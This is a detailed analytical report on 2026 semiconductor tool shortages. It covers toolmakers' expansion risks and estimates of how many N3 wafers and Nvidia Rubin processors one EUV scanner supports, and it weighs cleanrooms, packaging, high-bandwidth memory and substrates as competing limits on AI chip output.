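Suppose chipmakers need 130 etchers a year from a company that can build 100. They fear that the company will cut everyone's order, so they ask for 170. The company believes them and expands its capacity to 170. In the first year with the new capacity, it delivers all 170, which is 40 more than its customers can use. The next year they still need 130, but they have 40 to spare, so they order only 90, and the company's plant runs at 53 percent of capacity. If the company had expanded to 130, its plant would have been full in both years.

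Strict double ordering, where a buyer places the same order with two suppliers and cancels one, is harder with tools than with most products. A chipmaker cannot order an EUV scanner from a second supplier, and its recipes are tuned to a particular maker's etcher. Duplication is more likely in orders for chips. If a cloud company asks both SK hynix and Samsung for the same memory chips, each may order tools to make them. The toolmakers then receive genuine orders from two customers, although only one of the new production lines will have work. Wei's remark that the sum of his customers' honest requests is not true describes a similar problem at TSMC.

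Tool sales can also fall sharply even if chipmakers haven't ordered too many. Chipmakers buy most of their tools to add capacity, so sales depend on how fast the chip industry is growing rather than on how large it is. A chipmaker with 1,000 tools that expands by 20 percent buys 200. If it expands by only 10 percent the next year, it buys 120. Its output is still growing, but its suppliers' sales to it, excluding replacements and service, have fallen by 40 percent.

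Something like this happened after the equipment shortage of 2021 and 2022. Demand for phones and computers weakened, memory prices fell, and memory makers cut their spending. Lam depends heavily on them, and its quarterly sales fell 39 percent, from 5.28 billion dollars at the end of 2022 to 3.21 billion in the middle of 2023. It announced about 1,300 job cuts in January 2023. Its sales did not return to the level of late 2022 until the September quarter of 2025.

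New American export controls made that fall worse, and duplicate orders were not its main cause. But Lam's experience shows that a long queue of orders gives little protection, which helps explain why toolmakers and their suppliers are careful about adding capacity in 2026.

Toolmakers can limit the danger by expanding in ways that are easy to reverse. ASML, for example, plans to assemble scanners faster in its existing space, which would not leave an empty building behind if demand fell. Toolmakers have also kept returning money to shareholders. Applied bought back 2 billion dollars of its own shares in its latest quarter, the most in more than eight years, and Tokyo Electron plans to buy back up to 150 billion yen of its own. The buybacks mean that toolmakers could afford to build more, but not necessarily that they are investing too little, since parts and skilled workers may limit them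 more than money does.

Suppliers that expand too little also risk losing business. Applied, Lam and Tokyo Electron compete for many of the same process steps, and a chipmaker that cannot get a tool from one of them may choose another for its next node. The new supplier then keeps that business for years. ASML risks less by being slow in EUV, where customers have to wait, but it lost about a year of growth in immersion scanners after it planned for lower demand in 2025.

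### Do multi-year commitments remove the risk?

The usual reply is that customers are now committing for years rather than months, and there is good evidence for this. Besides the toolmakers' contracts for 2028, ASML's customers are asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, and TSMC's board has approved far more spending than the company can carry out in 2026. In packaging, the Taiwanese company Powertech said that two customers had booked all the capacity of its newest technology through 2030, the Taipei Times reports.

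These commitments do reduce the risk. A toolmaker with firm orders for 2028 has two years to notice that new orders are falling, and it can stop expanding before it finishes its backlog. Deposits would cover part of its losses.

Contracts protect toolmakers much less in a general downturn. A supplier may enforce a contract against one customer that changes its mind, but it will hesitate if all its largest customers want to delay at once, because it needs their orders for the next node. Customers usually ask to postpone deliveries rather than cancel them, but a two-year delay can leave a supplier's plant as empty as a cancellation would. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, made similar concessions to its own customers in 2023, when it renegotiated some of its long-term agreements and accepted payments from customers that took fewer wafers than they had promised.

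The commitments also depend on the same source of money. TSMC, the memory makers and the packagers are all expanding mainly for AI, and a few cloud companies pay for much of it. Hill expects those companies' capital spending to rise by more than 50 percent in 2027. If it rose by much less, chipmakers with separate contracts would all want fewer tools at the same time.

Investors are already worried about this. Technology shares fell in Asia on 30 October after Alphabet, Intel and Amazon dropped overnight amid doubts about the returns on AI spending. Tokyo Electron closed down 5 percent that day, before it published its forecast. Lam's shares fell immediately after it reported record results. Share prices can fall for many reasons, but strong current sales no longer reassure every investor.

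### Hou's reassurance in November

On 23 November Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, met representatives of industry and finance to support confidence in the economy amid doubts about AI, according to DIGITIMES' *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026). One worry was the resignation of Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Applied Materials posts impressive 53% jump in revenue as it beats expectations* that some investors feared instability at Nvidia would spread to the rest of the chip industry. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, described both the resignation and the American midterm elections as short-lived shocks.

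After the meeting, Cliff Hou, speaking as chairman of the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association, said no customers had adjusted their orders or shipments in response to these events. Newtalk reported that he expected Taiwan's chip industry output to grow 41 percent, from 6.5 trillion Taiwan dollars in 2025 to 9.19 trillion in 2026. Terry Tsao, SEMI's president for Taiwan, said demand would still exceed supply in 2028 and 2029.

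Hou's statement is good evidence that the news about Nvidia had not caused an immediate drop in orders, because he is in a position to know. It is much weaker evidence about whether those orders are inflated. Only 11 days had passed since Huang's resignation became public, and chipmakers and their customers plan years ahead. A customer that has ordered too much also has no reason to cut its order while chips are scarce. It will wait until deliveries catch up, so orders would be stable whether or not they were inflated. Hou was also speaking at an event meant to calm the markets.

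Suppliers could better test whether orders reflect real need by asking customers for larger deposits or offering them an earlier slot. Customers who need the machines should accept, while those who ordered extra would be more likely to hesitate.

### An opening for smaller toolmakers

On 11 November Hou told a meeting of Taiwan's national industrial federation that the shortage of local equipment makers could change. The federation had invited him to suggest how traditional industries could share in the AI boom. European, American and Japanese companies have dominated the equipment market for decades, but Hou saw a large opportunity for Taiwanese firms in increasingly complex back-end processes such as packaging and testing, as SETN's *台積電侯永清替傳產指進軍半導體新路* (2026) reports.

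Packaging is a sensible place for newcomers to start. Packaging features are much larger than those on the wafer, so the machines don't need to be as precise as a scanner, and the methods are changing quickly enough for new suppliers to compete. Taiwanese companies such as Grand Process Technology and Scientech already sell wet-processing tools for advanced packaging, and they are close to their customers. Hou pointed out that TSMC can get gases, chemicals and many kinds of equipment from anywhere in Taiwan within a few hours by high-speed rail.

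He identified software integration as the main obstacle. A machine in a modern fab has to exchange data with the factory's control system and nearby tools, and a company that makes good mechanical equipment may have little experience with this.

The opportunity in packaging and testing equipment is much smaller than the one for the large toolmakers. SEMI expects 2028 sales of $10 billion for packaging equipment and $23.5 billion for testing equipment, compared with $220 billion for wafer fab equipment. Still, a small company could grow quickly by winning a few percent of the packaging market. SEMI also expects Taiwan to spend the most on chip equipment and materials in 2028.

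Smaller suppliers of wafer-processing tools are also growing, though not always as fast as the leaders. Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of deposition tools, increased its quarterly sales by 35.5 percent to 88.6 billion yen but left its full-year forecast unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales* (2026). Expanding is riskier for small toolmakers because they may depend on one or two customers and have less money to survive a year without orders.

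## How do missing tools become missing AI chips?

A production line can make only as many wafers as its scarcest group of tools can process. If EUV scanners are that group, one missing scanner reduces the output of TSMC's N3 process by about 2,500 wafers a month, enough for roughly 16,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors (plausible range about 9,000 to 30,000). Most of the loss comes around a year after the scanner should have arrived.

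### The scarcest group of tools

The capacity of a group of tools depends on how often each wafer needs them as well as on how fast they are:

**wafers per month = tools × wafers per hour × working hours ÷ passes per wafer**

As an illustration, an EUV scanner might expose 160 wafers an hour with 80 percent uptime, meaning it can work 80 percent of the time. If each wafer needs 20 EUV passes, or trips through the scanner, the scanner can support about 4,700 finished wafers in an average month of 730 hours (160 × 730 × 0.8 ÷ 20).

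A planner repeats this calculation for every group of tools, and the lowest result is the capacity of the line. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave numbers for a more realistic example in a March 2026 podcast interview. An N3 wafer has about 70 patterned layers, of which 20 need EUV. He estimates that an EUV scanner handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and is up 90 percent of the time, so each one supports about 2,460 wafers a month. The other 50 layers need DUV scanners. An older article, AnandTech's *TSMC*, puts the fastest at 275 wafers an hour, which gives about 3,610 wafers a month at the same uptime.

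Suppose TSMC wants a line that makes 25,000 wafers a month. The line needs 11 EUV scanners and 7 DUV scanners. If one of the DUV scanners doesn't arrive, the line can make only 21,700 wafers a month. Nine EUV scanners would be enough for that, so two of the eleven are surplus, and a twelfth wouldn't increase output. A real line would need more DUV scanners, because they rarely run at top speed.

How the fab assigns its scanners to layers makes little difference to its output. *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Frederick Chen, 2026) compares two ways of using four scanners on four layers. Each scanner can print one layer all the time, or all four can print the first layer and then move on to the next. Ignoring the time spent changing masks, the line finishes the same number of wafers in four days either way.

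TSMC's Wei told analysts in July that when the company has a bottleneck, it puts more money into "the bottleneck tools", sometimes in wafer processing and sometimes in packaging and testing, according to TSMC's transcript. Testers were among the tools in short supply at the time. EUV scanners cost so much that a chipmaker would normally buy enough of the cheaper tools to keep them busy, so the scanners usually limit an advanced fab's output. But when an etcher takes a year to arrive, it can easily become the limit instead.

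### How many wafers does one EUV scanner support?

The scanner's real speed is the least certain number in the calculation. ASML rates its current low-NA model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. A fab that needs a higher dose of light than the rating assumes has to expose each wafer for longer. The scanner also loses time to mask changes, calibration and gaps between batches.

Frederick Chen argues for an even lower speed, based on an order for EUV scanners that SK hynix disclosed in March. He takes the order, worth about 8 billion dollars, to be for roughly 40 machines, and assumes that half of them will support an extra 100,000 memory wafers a month with five EUV layers each. Those 20 scanners would have to make 500,000 passes a month, or 25,000 each, which is 43 wafers an hour at 80 percent uptime. At 58 an hour, SK hynix would have needed only 15 scanners, so he concludes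 that the real speed is below about 50.

This conclusion depends on SK hynix buying only the scanners it needs for that one expansion. Chipmakers were ordering tools early in 2026, and if some of the 20 scanners are for later growth, the real speed is higher, so his estimate works better as a lower bound. At 50 wafers an hour and 80 percent uptime, a scanner supports 1,460 N3 wafers a month.

An older SemiAnalysis estimate is close to that, at about 15,000 N3 wafers a month for ten scanners. But it may well describe the first version of N3, and Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's later N3E version needs far fewer EUV layers.

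The size of TSMC's scanner fleet also suggests that 1,460 is too low. Supply-chain estimates put N3 capacity at 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would take 123 scanners at 1,460 wafers each. Patel estimates that the whole industry has 250 to 300 EUV scanners, and TSMC once said it had half of those installed. If it still does, it has at most 150, which would leave at most 27 for N5 and N2 together. At Patel's speed, N3 would need 73 scanners, which is much more plausible.

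160 wafers an hour is a reasonable top of the range, since it lies within the 120 to 175 that AnandTech gave for earlier EUV machines and well below the current model's rating. Patel's figure of 75 is deliberately simple and ignores improvements in newer machines. A scanner missing in 2026 would have been new, so the true loss is probably somewhat more than 2,460 wafers a month.

### From wafers to AI processors

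A low-NA scanner prints an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, so a single chip can't normally be larger than 858 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has about 82 times that area, but it is round, so some chips at the edge are incomplete. A standard formula for this loss gives about 60 whole chips of that size per wafer.

Yield is the share of those chips that work. TSMC does not publish it for individual products, so the 65 percent used here is an assumption. At that yield, each wafer provides 39 good chips. Nvidia's B200 joins two large chips in one processor, so an N3 wafer would provide enough for about 19 or 20 processors of that type. Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans for 2027, joins four, so a wafer would provide enough for half as many.

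This counts only the main chips. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply far fewer Rubin processors per wafer. They calculate that 25 percent of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could instead make about 0.7 million Rubin processors or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7, which is 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. Their Rubin figure is most likely lower because it includes the other N3 chips in Nvidia's racks, such as the central processors and network switches. They may also assume a yield below 65 percent.

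Patel's estimate for a whole data centre somewhat supports the figure of 6.4. He says a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. At 6.4 processors per wafer, that is about 350,000 processors using 2.8 kilowatts each, which is plausible once cooling and networking are included. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, though, so they may share errors.

| One EUV scanner on N3 | Low | Middle | High |
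|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 50 | 75 | 160 |
| Uptime | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| EUV passes per wafer | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Finished wafers per month** | **1,460** | **2,460** | **4,670** |
| Rubin processors per month, at 6.4 per wafer | 9,300 | 16,000 | 30,000 |
| TPU v7 processors per month, at 13.7 per wafer | 20,000 | 34,000 | 64,000 |
| Two-chip processors per month, main chips only | 28,000 | 48,000 | 91,000 |

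In the middle case, a scanner that is missing for a full year costs about 190,000 Rubin processors.

The result holds only if EUV tools are the scarcest and everything else is available, including cleanroom space, memory, packaging and substrates. If the line is short of etchers or space for another scanner, the missing scanner doesn't reduce chip output. The table also assumes that TSMC would have used every extra wafer for AI. If 60 percent of them had gone to AI, the middle estimate for Rubin would fall to about 9,500 a month.

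Memory makers need EUV scanners too. By Patel's count, a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 2 million EUV passes, with 1.1 million for N3 wafers and the rest for memory and some supporting chips made on N5. That occupies about three and a half scanners for a year, fewer than two of them on N3. If a scanner shortage affected all these products in proportion, each missing machine would mean about 100,000 fewer Rubins a year, rather than 190,000.

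Patel values the three and a half scanners at $1.2 billion and the data centre that depends on them at about $50 billion.

### Which year's chips are lost?

A scanner missing in 2026 mostly means fewer AI chips in 2027, because the first packaged chips come about 45 to 60 weeks after a scanner reaches the fab. This estimate is based on the installation, calibration and production times given earlier.

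| Scanner due | First packaged chips |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Mid-November 2026 to late February 2027 |
| 1 July 2026 | Mid-May to late August 2027 |
| 31 December 2026 | Mid-November 2027 to late February 2028 |

If the scanner due in July never arrives, TSMC loses four to eight months of that scanner's output in 2027. At 16,000 Rubin processors a month, that is about 65,000 to 120,000 processors. But most missing tools are only late. If a scanner arrives three months late, TSMC loses about three months of its output, or 47,000 processors, and nothing after that.

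Smaller tools are quicker to install, so a missing etcher would reduce output sooner than a missing larger tool. But in a new fab, one missing type of tool can delay all production, because wafers must go through every essential step.

A tool shortage in 2026 would first affect the TSMC fabs due to start production in 2027. In October the company said that a new N3 fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, would start volume production in the first half of 2027, according to Zhang. Its second Arizona fab was installing tools at the time and should start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. Both need most of their first tools in 2026 or early 2027. Another N3 fab in Tainan and one in Japan will not start until 2028, so they depend more on what toolmakers deliver in 2027. The earlier date for Arizona suggests that TSMC was getting the tools it needed there, although it may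 have given that fab priority over others.

### How much N3 and N2 capacity does TSMC have?

TSMC does not publish its capacity for each node. The monthly figures come from supply-chain sources, mostly through the Taiwanese press.

| Date | N3, wafers per month | N2, wafers per month | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | Not given | iNews24 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | Not given | TechNode |
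| End of 2026 | 180,000 | 90,000 | iNews24 |
| Middle of 2027 | 210,000 | 110,000 | iNews24 |

The newest of these estimates date from 14 September, when iNews24 relayed a report by Taiwan's United Daily News on TSMC's plans for 2027, which TSMC had reportedly shared with its suppliers. *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the same 180,000 for N3 at the end of 2026, up from an earlier target of 150,000, and nearly 100,000 for N2. It also relies on United Daily News, so the agreement on N3 is weak confirmation. In August, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) also gave the higher figure for N2.

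The estimate for the second quarter, from another TechNode report, is harder to reconcile with the others. It implies that N3 capacity grew by at least 30,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 but will grow by at most 20,000 in the second half. The sources may be measuring different things, perhaps wafers produced in one case and the capacity of installed tools in the other.

TSMC gives growth rates instead of wafer counts. In October it said the annual capacity of the N2 family would more than double in 2027. The supply-chain figures show N2 growing by only 22 percent between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027, but they and TSMC could both be right because N2 started 2026 from a very low level. If it rose steadily to 90,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, it averaged about 45,000 over 2026, and an average of 110,000 in 2027 would be more than twice as much.

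At a technology event earlier in 2026, TSMC showed a chart with N2 capacity growing by about 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, and combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by about 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. When an analyst asked in July whether those rates still applied, Wei replied, "now is bigger."

By these estimates, the worked example's 2,460 wafers a month per scanner are about 1.4 percent of N3 capacity at the end of 2026. N3 capacity is supposed to grow by 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during the year, which would take 20 to 24 new scanners, around a third of the low-NA machines ASML plans to ship in 2026. TSMC also needs scanners for N2, so it has a strong reason to reuse the ones it already owns.

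### How much of N3 goes to AI?

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. These figures include the central processors and networking chips in AI servers, so the share for AI accelerators alone is lower. The rest of N3 goes mainly to smartphones and other processors.

Their estimates date from March, before the reported increase in TSMC's N3 target from 150,000 to 180,000 wafers a month. Later reports do not update the percentages, but they suggest the same trend. High-performance computing rose from 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter to 68 percent in the third, while smartphones fell from 22 to 21 percent. But these shares cover all of TSMC's nodes, so they are weak evidence of how fast N3 is changing.

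The percentages and supply-chain estimates together allow a rough calculation. If N3 capacity rises steadily through 2026 and stays at 210,000 from the middle of 2027, TSMC can make about 1.8 million N3 wafers in 2026 and 2.4 million in 2027. AI's portion would grow from 1.1 million to 2.1 million. If AI kept its 60 percent share, the new capacity would give it only about 0.36 million more wafers. The other 0.63 million, nearly two-thirds of the growth, would come from giving AI a larger share rather than from adding capacity.

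A tool shortage is likely to hurt some AI companies far more than others, because they still compete with one another for these wafers. In Patel's account, Nvidia committed to large orders earlier than Google or Amazon did. When Google later asked for more, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps provide 5 to 10 percent extra in 2026. Patel pieced this together from supply-chain data and calls it his own narrative. Monica Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that supply-chain sources in September still described Nvidia and Apple as TSMC's dominant customers for advanced capacity, though Amazon's chip unit Annapurna was getting more N3 wafers.

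### How can TSMC make more AI chips without new tools?

Besides upgrading its scanners, TSMC can convert older lines, share work between fabs, raise yields and take wafers away from other products.

TSMC is already converting N5 tools to N3 in Taiwan. N5 uses EUV, so the old lines include EUV scanners. Conversion is quick and cheap because TSMC has already paid for the building and much of the machinery, according to TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*.

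A line converted from N5 to N3 makes fewer wafers because N3 needs more EUV passes. If an N5 wafer takes 14 passes, the scanners that supported 10,000 N5 wafers a month can support only 7,000 on N3. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors use a version of N5, and Chiam and colleagues expect Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. Converting those lines too early would therefore reduce TSMC's output of AI chips in the short run. TSMC should be able to convert more lines as Nvidia's customers move to Rubin.

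TSMC has not said how many tools it has converted. Its revenue suggests that N5 production has not shrunk much so far. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, N5 fell from 33 to 28 percent of wafer revenue, but total revenue grew by 16 percent, so N5 sales in dollars were almost unchanged. N3 sales rose by about 28 percent. Higher prices may explain part of that increase, since TechNode reported that TSMC was planning to charge up to 15 percent more for N3 in the second half of the year.

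TSMC can send N3 wafers to another fab for some processing steps. Chiam and colleagues expected it to do this and to run N3 at more than 100 percent of its official capacity in the second half of 2026. In July TSMC confirmed that it was using capacity flexibly across N7, N5 and N3.

N7 lines can help most with the 50 or so layers that N3 prints with DUV. They add little EUV capacity, because most N7 production doesn't use EUV. The N5 lines have EUV scanners, but those lines are busy too. The gain is therefore probably a few percent of N3 output, and is largest where N3 is short of a common tool such as an etcher.

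Moving the tools themselves takes longer. A scanner produces nothing while engineers take it apart, ship it and calibrate it again, so TSMC could lose several months of the scanner's output. The move makes sense only if the first fab has little work for the scanner or the second fab badly needs it.

**Raising yield** produces more working chips without using more tool time. AI processors benefit more than phone chips because they are larger and so more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. With 0.05 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 858 square millimetres has a yield of 65 percent. If TSMC removes a fifth of the defects, the yield rises to 71 percent, which gives 9 percent more good chips. For a chip of 100 square millimetres, the same improvement gives only 1 percent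 more.

N3 has been in production since 2023, so TSMC has probably made the easiest yield improvements already. Better yield could still provide what seems a possible 5 to 10 percent more large chips, but much more would be surprising. Chip designers already get some of the benefit by adding spare circuits, which let them sell chips with a few defects. N2 is newer and probably has more room to improve, though TSMC says its yield is already good.

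**Shifting wafers from phones to AI** is the largest of the four. Moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers on N3 to AI in 2026 would free about 109,000 wafers, the number that 3.7 extra EUV scanners would support in a year. Moving all 437,000 would be equivalent to adding about 15 scanners. TSMC needs no new wafer-processing tools for this, because phone and AI processors use the same N3 lines.

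Phone makers may give up some of these wafers voluntarily. Rising memory prices make phones more expensive, and in March Chiam and colleagues saw signs that smartphone sales would fall by more than 10 percent. However, TSMC's smartphone revenue grew by 10 percent between the second and third quarters, possibly because of seasonal orders for new phones and the start of N2 production.

Wafer capacity that has already shifted to AI can't be shifted again. If AI takes 86 percent of N3 in 2027, giving it the rest would increase its supply by only 16 percent. Patel argues that phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up. That seems too strong for 2026, when they and other non-AI products still use about 40 percent of N3, but it is nearly right for 2027. Some phone demand, including Apple's, is also moving to N2, which AI processors will need later.

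Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested the more drastic option of making AI processors on 7-nanometre lines that need little or no EUV. He pointed out that Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 performs about a third as many calculations per second as the newer B100 at the same numerical precision, and that part of the difference comes from better design. Patel replied that raw speed understates the gap, because large AI models run on many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Chips with fewer transistors have to exchange data more often. In one test with the same models, Blackwell was about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, although its raw speed was only two or three times as high.

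Hopper and Blackwell come from the same family of processes, so the 20-fold difference shows how much chip and network design matter. Designers could bring some of those improvements to N7. Patel accepts this, but says some of Rubin's features would be impossible on N7. He thinks companies might still use N7 if computing power became valuable enough. They would need new designs first, and each chip would use more electricity for the same work, so N7 chips are unlikely to replace many of the N3 processors lost in 2027.

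## Are tools the tightest limit on AI chip output?

By the end of 2026, tools probably limited TSMC's output of advanced wafers more than anything else did. Earlier in the year, space for the tools was at least as scarce. The tightest limit on output of finished AI processors is less clear, because they also need high-bandwidth memory, which may be even scarcer than wafers.

### Wei's complaint in Arizona

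TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. C.C. Wei told customers in his speech that he had no more wafers to share with them. He said TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers to the ceremony "because they did not give us enough tools", and that this shortage kept it from making enough wafers. According to TechSpot, he pointed out Christophe Fouquet of ASML and Tim Archer, the head of Lam Research, and told customers to remember their faces. He joked that Prabu Raja, who runs Applied Materials' chip products group according to SETN, did not dare raise his hand.

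The audience laughed, but Wei ended more seriously, saying that TSMC continues to expand while the suppliers "continue to be short of delivery" (Edser, 2026, *'They did not give us enough tools'*).

Wei knows what TSMC has ordered and what has arrived, so his statement is strong evidence that some tools are late. It also goes further than TSMC's formal statements to investors, which changed from "no bottlenecks" in July to tight tool supply in October.

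He also had reasons to exaggerate. Blaming the toolmakers takes pressure off TSMC, and doing it in front of customers pushes the toolmakers to serve TSMC first. Prices may also have played a part. In July, *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash* (Hsiao, 2026) described an unusual confrontation between ASML and TSMC, its largest customer, over a reported plan to charge more for lithography machines. A buyer that can complain about late deliveries can more easily resist a price rise.

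ASML, at least, agrees with Wei about 2027 and 2028, when it expects demand to exceed its supply (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

### What the toolmakers say

Neither TechSpot nor SETN reports an answer from the three executives. But toolmakers had been discussing the limits on chip production all year, and at first they mostly blamed a lack of cleanrooms.

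In January, Lam's managers expected a shortage of cleanroom space to hold back equipment spending until new fabs opened in 2027 and 2028, according to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's investor call. They could not say how much growth the industry was losing. Futurum Research's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains* (2026) also reports that Lam named cleanrooms as the constraint.

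By August this was changing. In Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Gary Dickerson told investors that customers had found new ways to deal with the lack of space and then asked for many more tools in 2026.

| 2026 | Speaker | Limit described |
|---|---|---|
| January | Lam | Cleanroom space, until 2027–2028 |
| August | Applied | Cleanroom space, but customers were finding ways around it |
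| October | ASML | Its own planned output for 2027 and 2028 |
| October | Lam | Cleanroom space and some components |
| November | Applied | Cleanroom space |
| December | TSMC | Tool deliveries |

Archer gave investors a different account from Wei's in July, saying that Lam had been able to keep up with "really accelerated customer demand". He credited its factories and suppliers in several countries, according to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Like Wei, he had an audience to please, but Lam's sales partly support him. Taiwan's share of its revenue rose from 23 to 27 percent between the first and second quarters while its total revenue grew by 15 percent, so sales to Taiwan grew by about 35 percent. Some of this was service work or went to other chipmakers in Taiwan, but TSMC was almost certainly receiving more tools than before. Wei's complaint must therefore be that deliveries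 were growing too slowly.

The toolmakers could also argue that TSMC asked too late. None of the three has said this publicly, but TSMC's tool forecast for 2026 was still rising in July, when etchers and deposition tools already took about a year to arrive.

Toolmakers built more than they had planned. In July, Lam raised its estimate of the industry's 2026 spending on wafer fab equipment from $140 billion to the low $150 billions. By October the estimate was in the mid-$150 billions, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026). The estimate rose about 11 percent in a year when TSMC's own estimated needs nearly doubled. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to make Wei's complaint believable. It also suggests that much of the problem was the sudden rise in demand, for which TSMC's customers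 are at least as responsible as its suppliers.

### Cleanrooms and construction workers

A shortage of cleanrooms limits wafer output, as a shortage of tools does. In March, Chiam and colleagues argued that TSMC could not add N3 capacity until it had built space for the equipment. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years.

Chipmakers can get more output from their existing cleanroom space. Applied sells a new machine for growing thin crystal layers in memory fabs. It takes up 20 percent less cleanroom space than Applied's earlier models, so 25 percent more of them fit in the same area. TSMC's conversion of N5 lines to N3 and its scanner upgrades also need little or no new space.

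The shortage of space seems to be worse at memory makers than at TSMC. In January, Lam expected flash memory makers to wait until 2027 or 2028 before adding much capacity, because they had nowhere to put it. In August, Applied forecast a very large increase in sales to makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, as those companies began to open new cleanrooms. Applied was still talking about cleanrooms in November, only weeks before Wei blamed the tools, perhaps because it was describing the whole industry, including memory makers, rather than TSMC alone.

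The schedule for TSMC's second Arizona fab does not show whether the tools or the cleanroom was late. The fab was complete by January but is due to receive its first tools only in the fourth quarter. That gap could mean the tools were late, but "complete" may refer only to the building, before workers had installed all the air filters, pipes and power lines that a cleanroom needs.

New cleanrooms will make the tool shortage worse at first. Archer said in July that customers were trying to secure equipment to fill each new space as it opened.

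TSMC's shortage of experienced construction workers, which Caixin Global reported in September, mainly limits output in later years. A delay to a fab started in 2026 would reduce output from about 2028. TSMC will need even more workers if it carries out the American expansion Wei described in Arizona, which could bring its total investment there to $265 billion.

### Advanced packaging

Packaging, memory and substrates limit the output of finished processors, not of wafers. If TSMC makes enough wafers for 100,000 AI processors a month but there is only enough memory for 90,000, another scanner at TSMC won't increase the supply of AI processors.

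CoWoS packaging was one of the main limits in the first years of the AI boom. In March, Chiam and colleagues judged that it was still tight but easing, and that wafers had become the bigger problem. They noted that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expects, because any extra lines would stand idle. The lines can therefore be full even when packaging isn't limiting output.

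Packaging is also easier than wafer production to move to another company. TSMC's customers can use specialists such as ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia turned to Amkor to package some processors meant for China. Intel has a competing method called EMIB, which Google and Amazon use to different degrees. In August TSMC was outsourcing more of the step that attaches chips to the wafer-sized base, according to a Wallstreetcn headline. Wallstreetcn expected this to ease the bottleneck.

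Supply-chain sources still described CoWoS capacity as tight in September. It probably still limits output almost as much as wafer supply does, but TSMC has more ways to ease a CoWoS shortage than a wafer shortage.

### High-bandwidth memory

Besides tools, memory is the strongest candidate for the tightest limit on finished AI processors. In August, a TSMC packaging expert whom the Chinese press calls "Mr CoWoS" said that the shortage of one type of substrate could be second only to the memory shortage in the next few years, according to another Wallstreetcn headline. That is a forecast, but he has a close view of what goes into an AI processor.

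Chiam and colleagues estimate that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the newer HBM4 will take close to four times as much. Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary memory, but they lose several bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM they gain.

Weaker sales of phones and computers would free up a limited amount of capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if these sales fell by 25 percent, the industry would free up ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But if HBM takes three times the capacity per bit, the same wafers would provide only about 27 percent more HBM, or 20 percent if it takes four times. They forecast that sales will fall by 10 to 15 percent, and expect memory makers to have planned for that already.

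Memory makers have little financial reason to switch production to HBM, because ordinary memory has become so expensive that it earns them about as much as HBM does at contract prices, or more. Chiam and colleagues expected AI companies to have to pay more for extra HBM, most visibly in negotiations over 2027 prices.

Newer processors also need more memory. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much HBM as Rubin but only twice as many large chips, so each wafer of those chips will need about twice as much memory. If HBM supply grew at the same rate as N3 capacity, memory would become the tighter limit as customers moved to Rubin Ultra.

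Memory makers are expanding, and Lam expects spending on DRAM equipment to grow faster in 2027 than spending on any other kind. But memory makers need scanners, etchers and deposition tools from the same suppliers as TSMC. A tool shortage at Samsung, SK hynix or Micron can therefore contribute to a shortage of HBM, even when TSMC has all the tools it can use.

### Substrates

Substrates are becoming harder to make as chipmakers need more of them. AI processors require larger substrates with more layers, made from materials that expand less when heated so that the substrate does not pull away from the chip. The Japanese suppliers that worried Unimicron's chairman in September provide, among other things, technologies related to ABF, the insulating film between the layers. TrendForce reports that Unimicron had held more than a dozen in-depth meetings with customers and Japanese suppliers over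 the previous 18 months.

That is good evidence of a serious supply problem, although Unimicron sells substrates and benefits when customers fear a shortage. There is less evidence that finished processors were already waiting for substrates in 2026. The danger is greater in 2027 and 2028. Some substrate machines ordered in November 2026 will not arrive until about May 2029, so production before then depends mostly on machines that substrate makers already own or have on order.

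### Electric power

A power shortage limits how many AI chips are in use. It would reduce TSMC's output only if customers stopped ordering chips they could not power.

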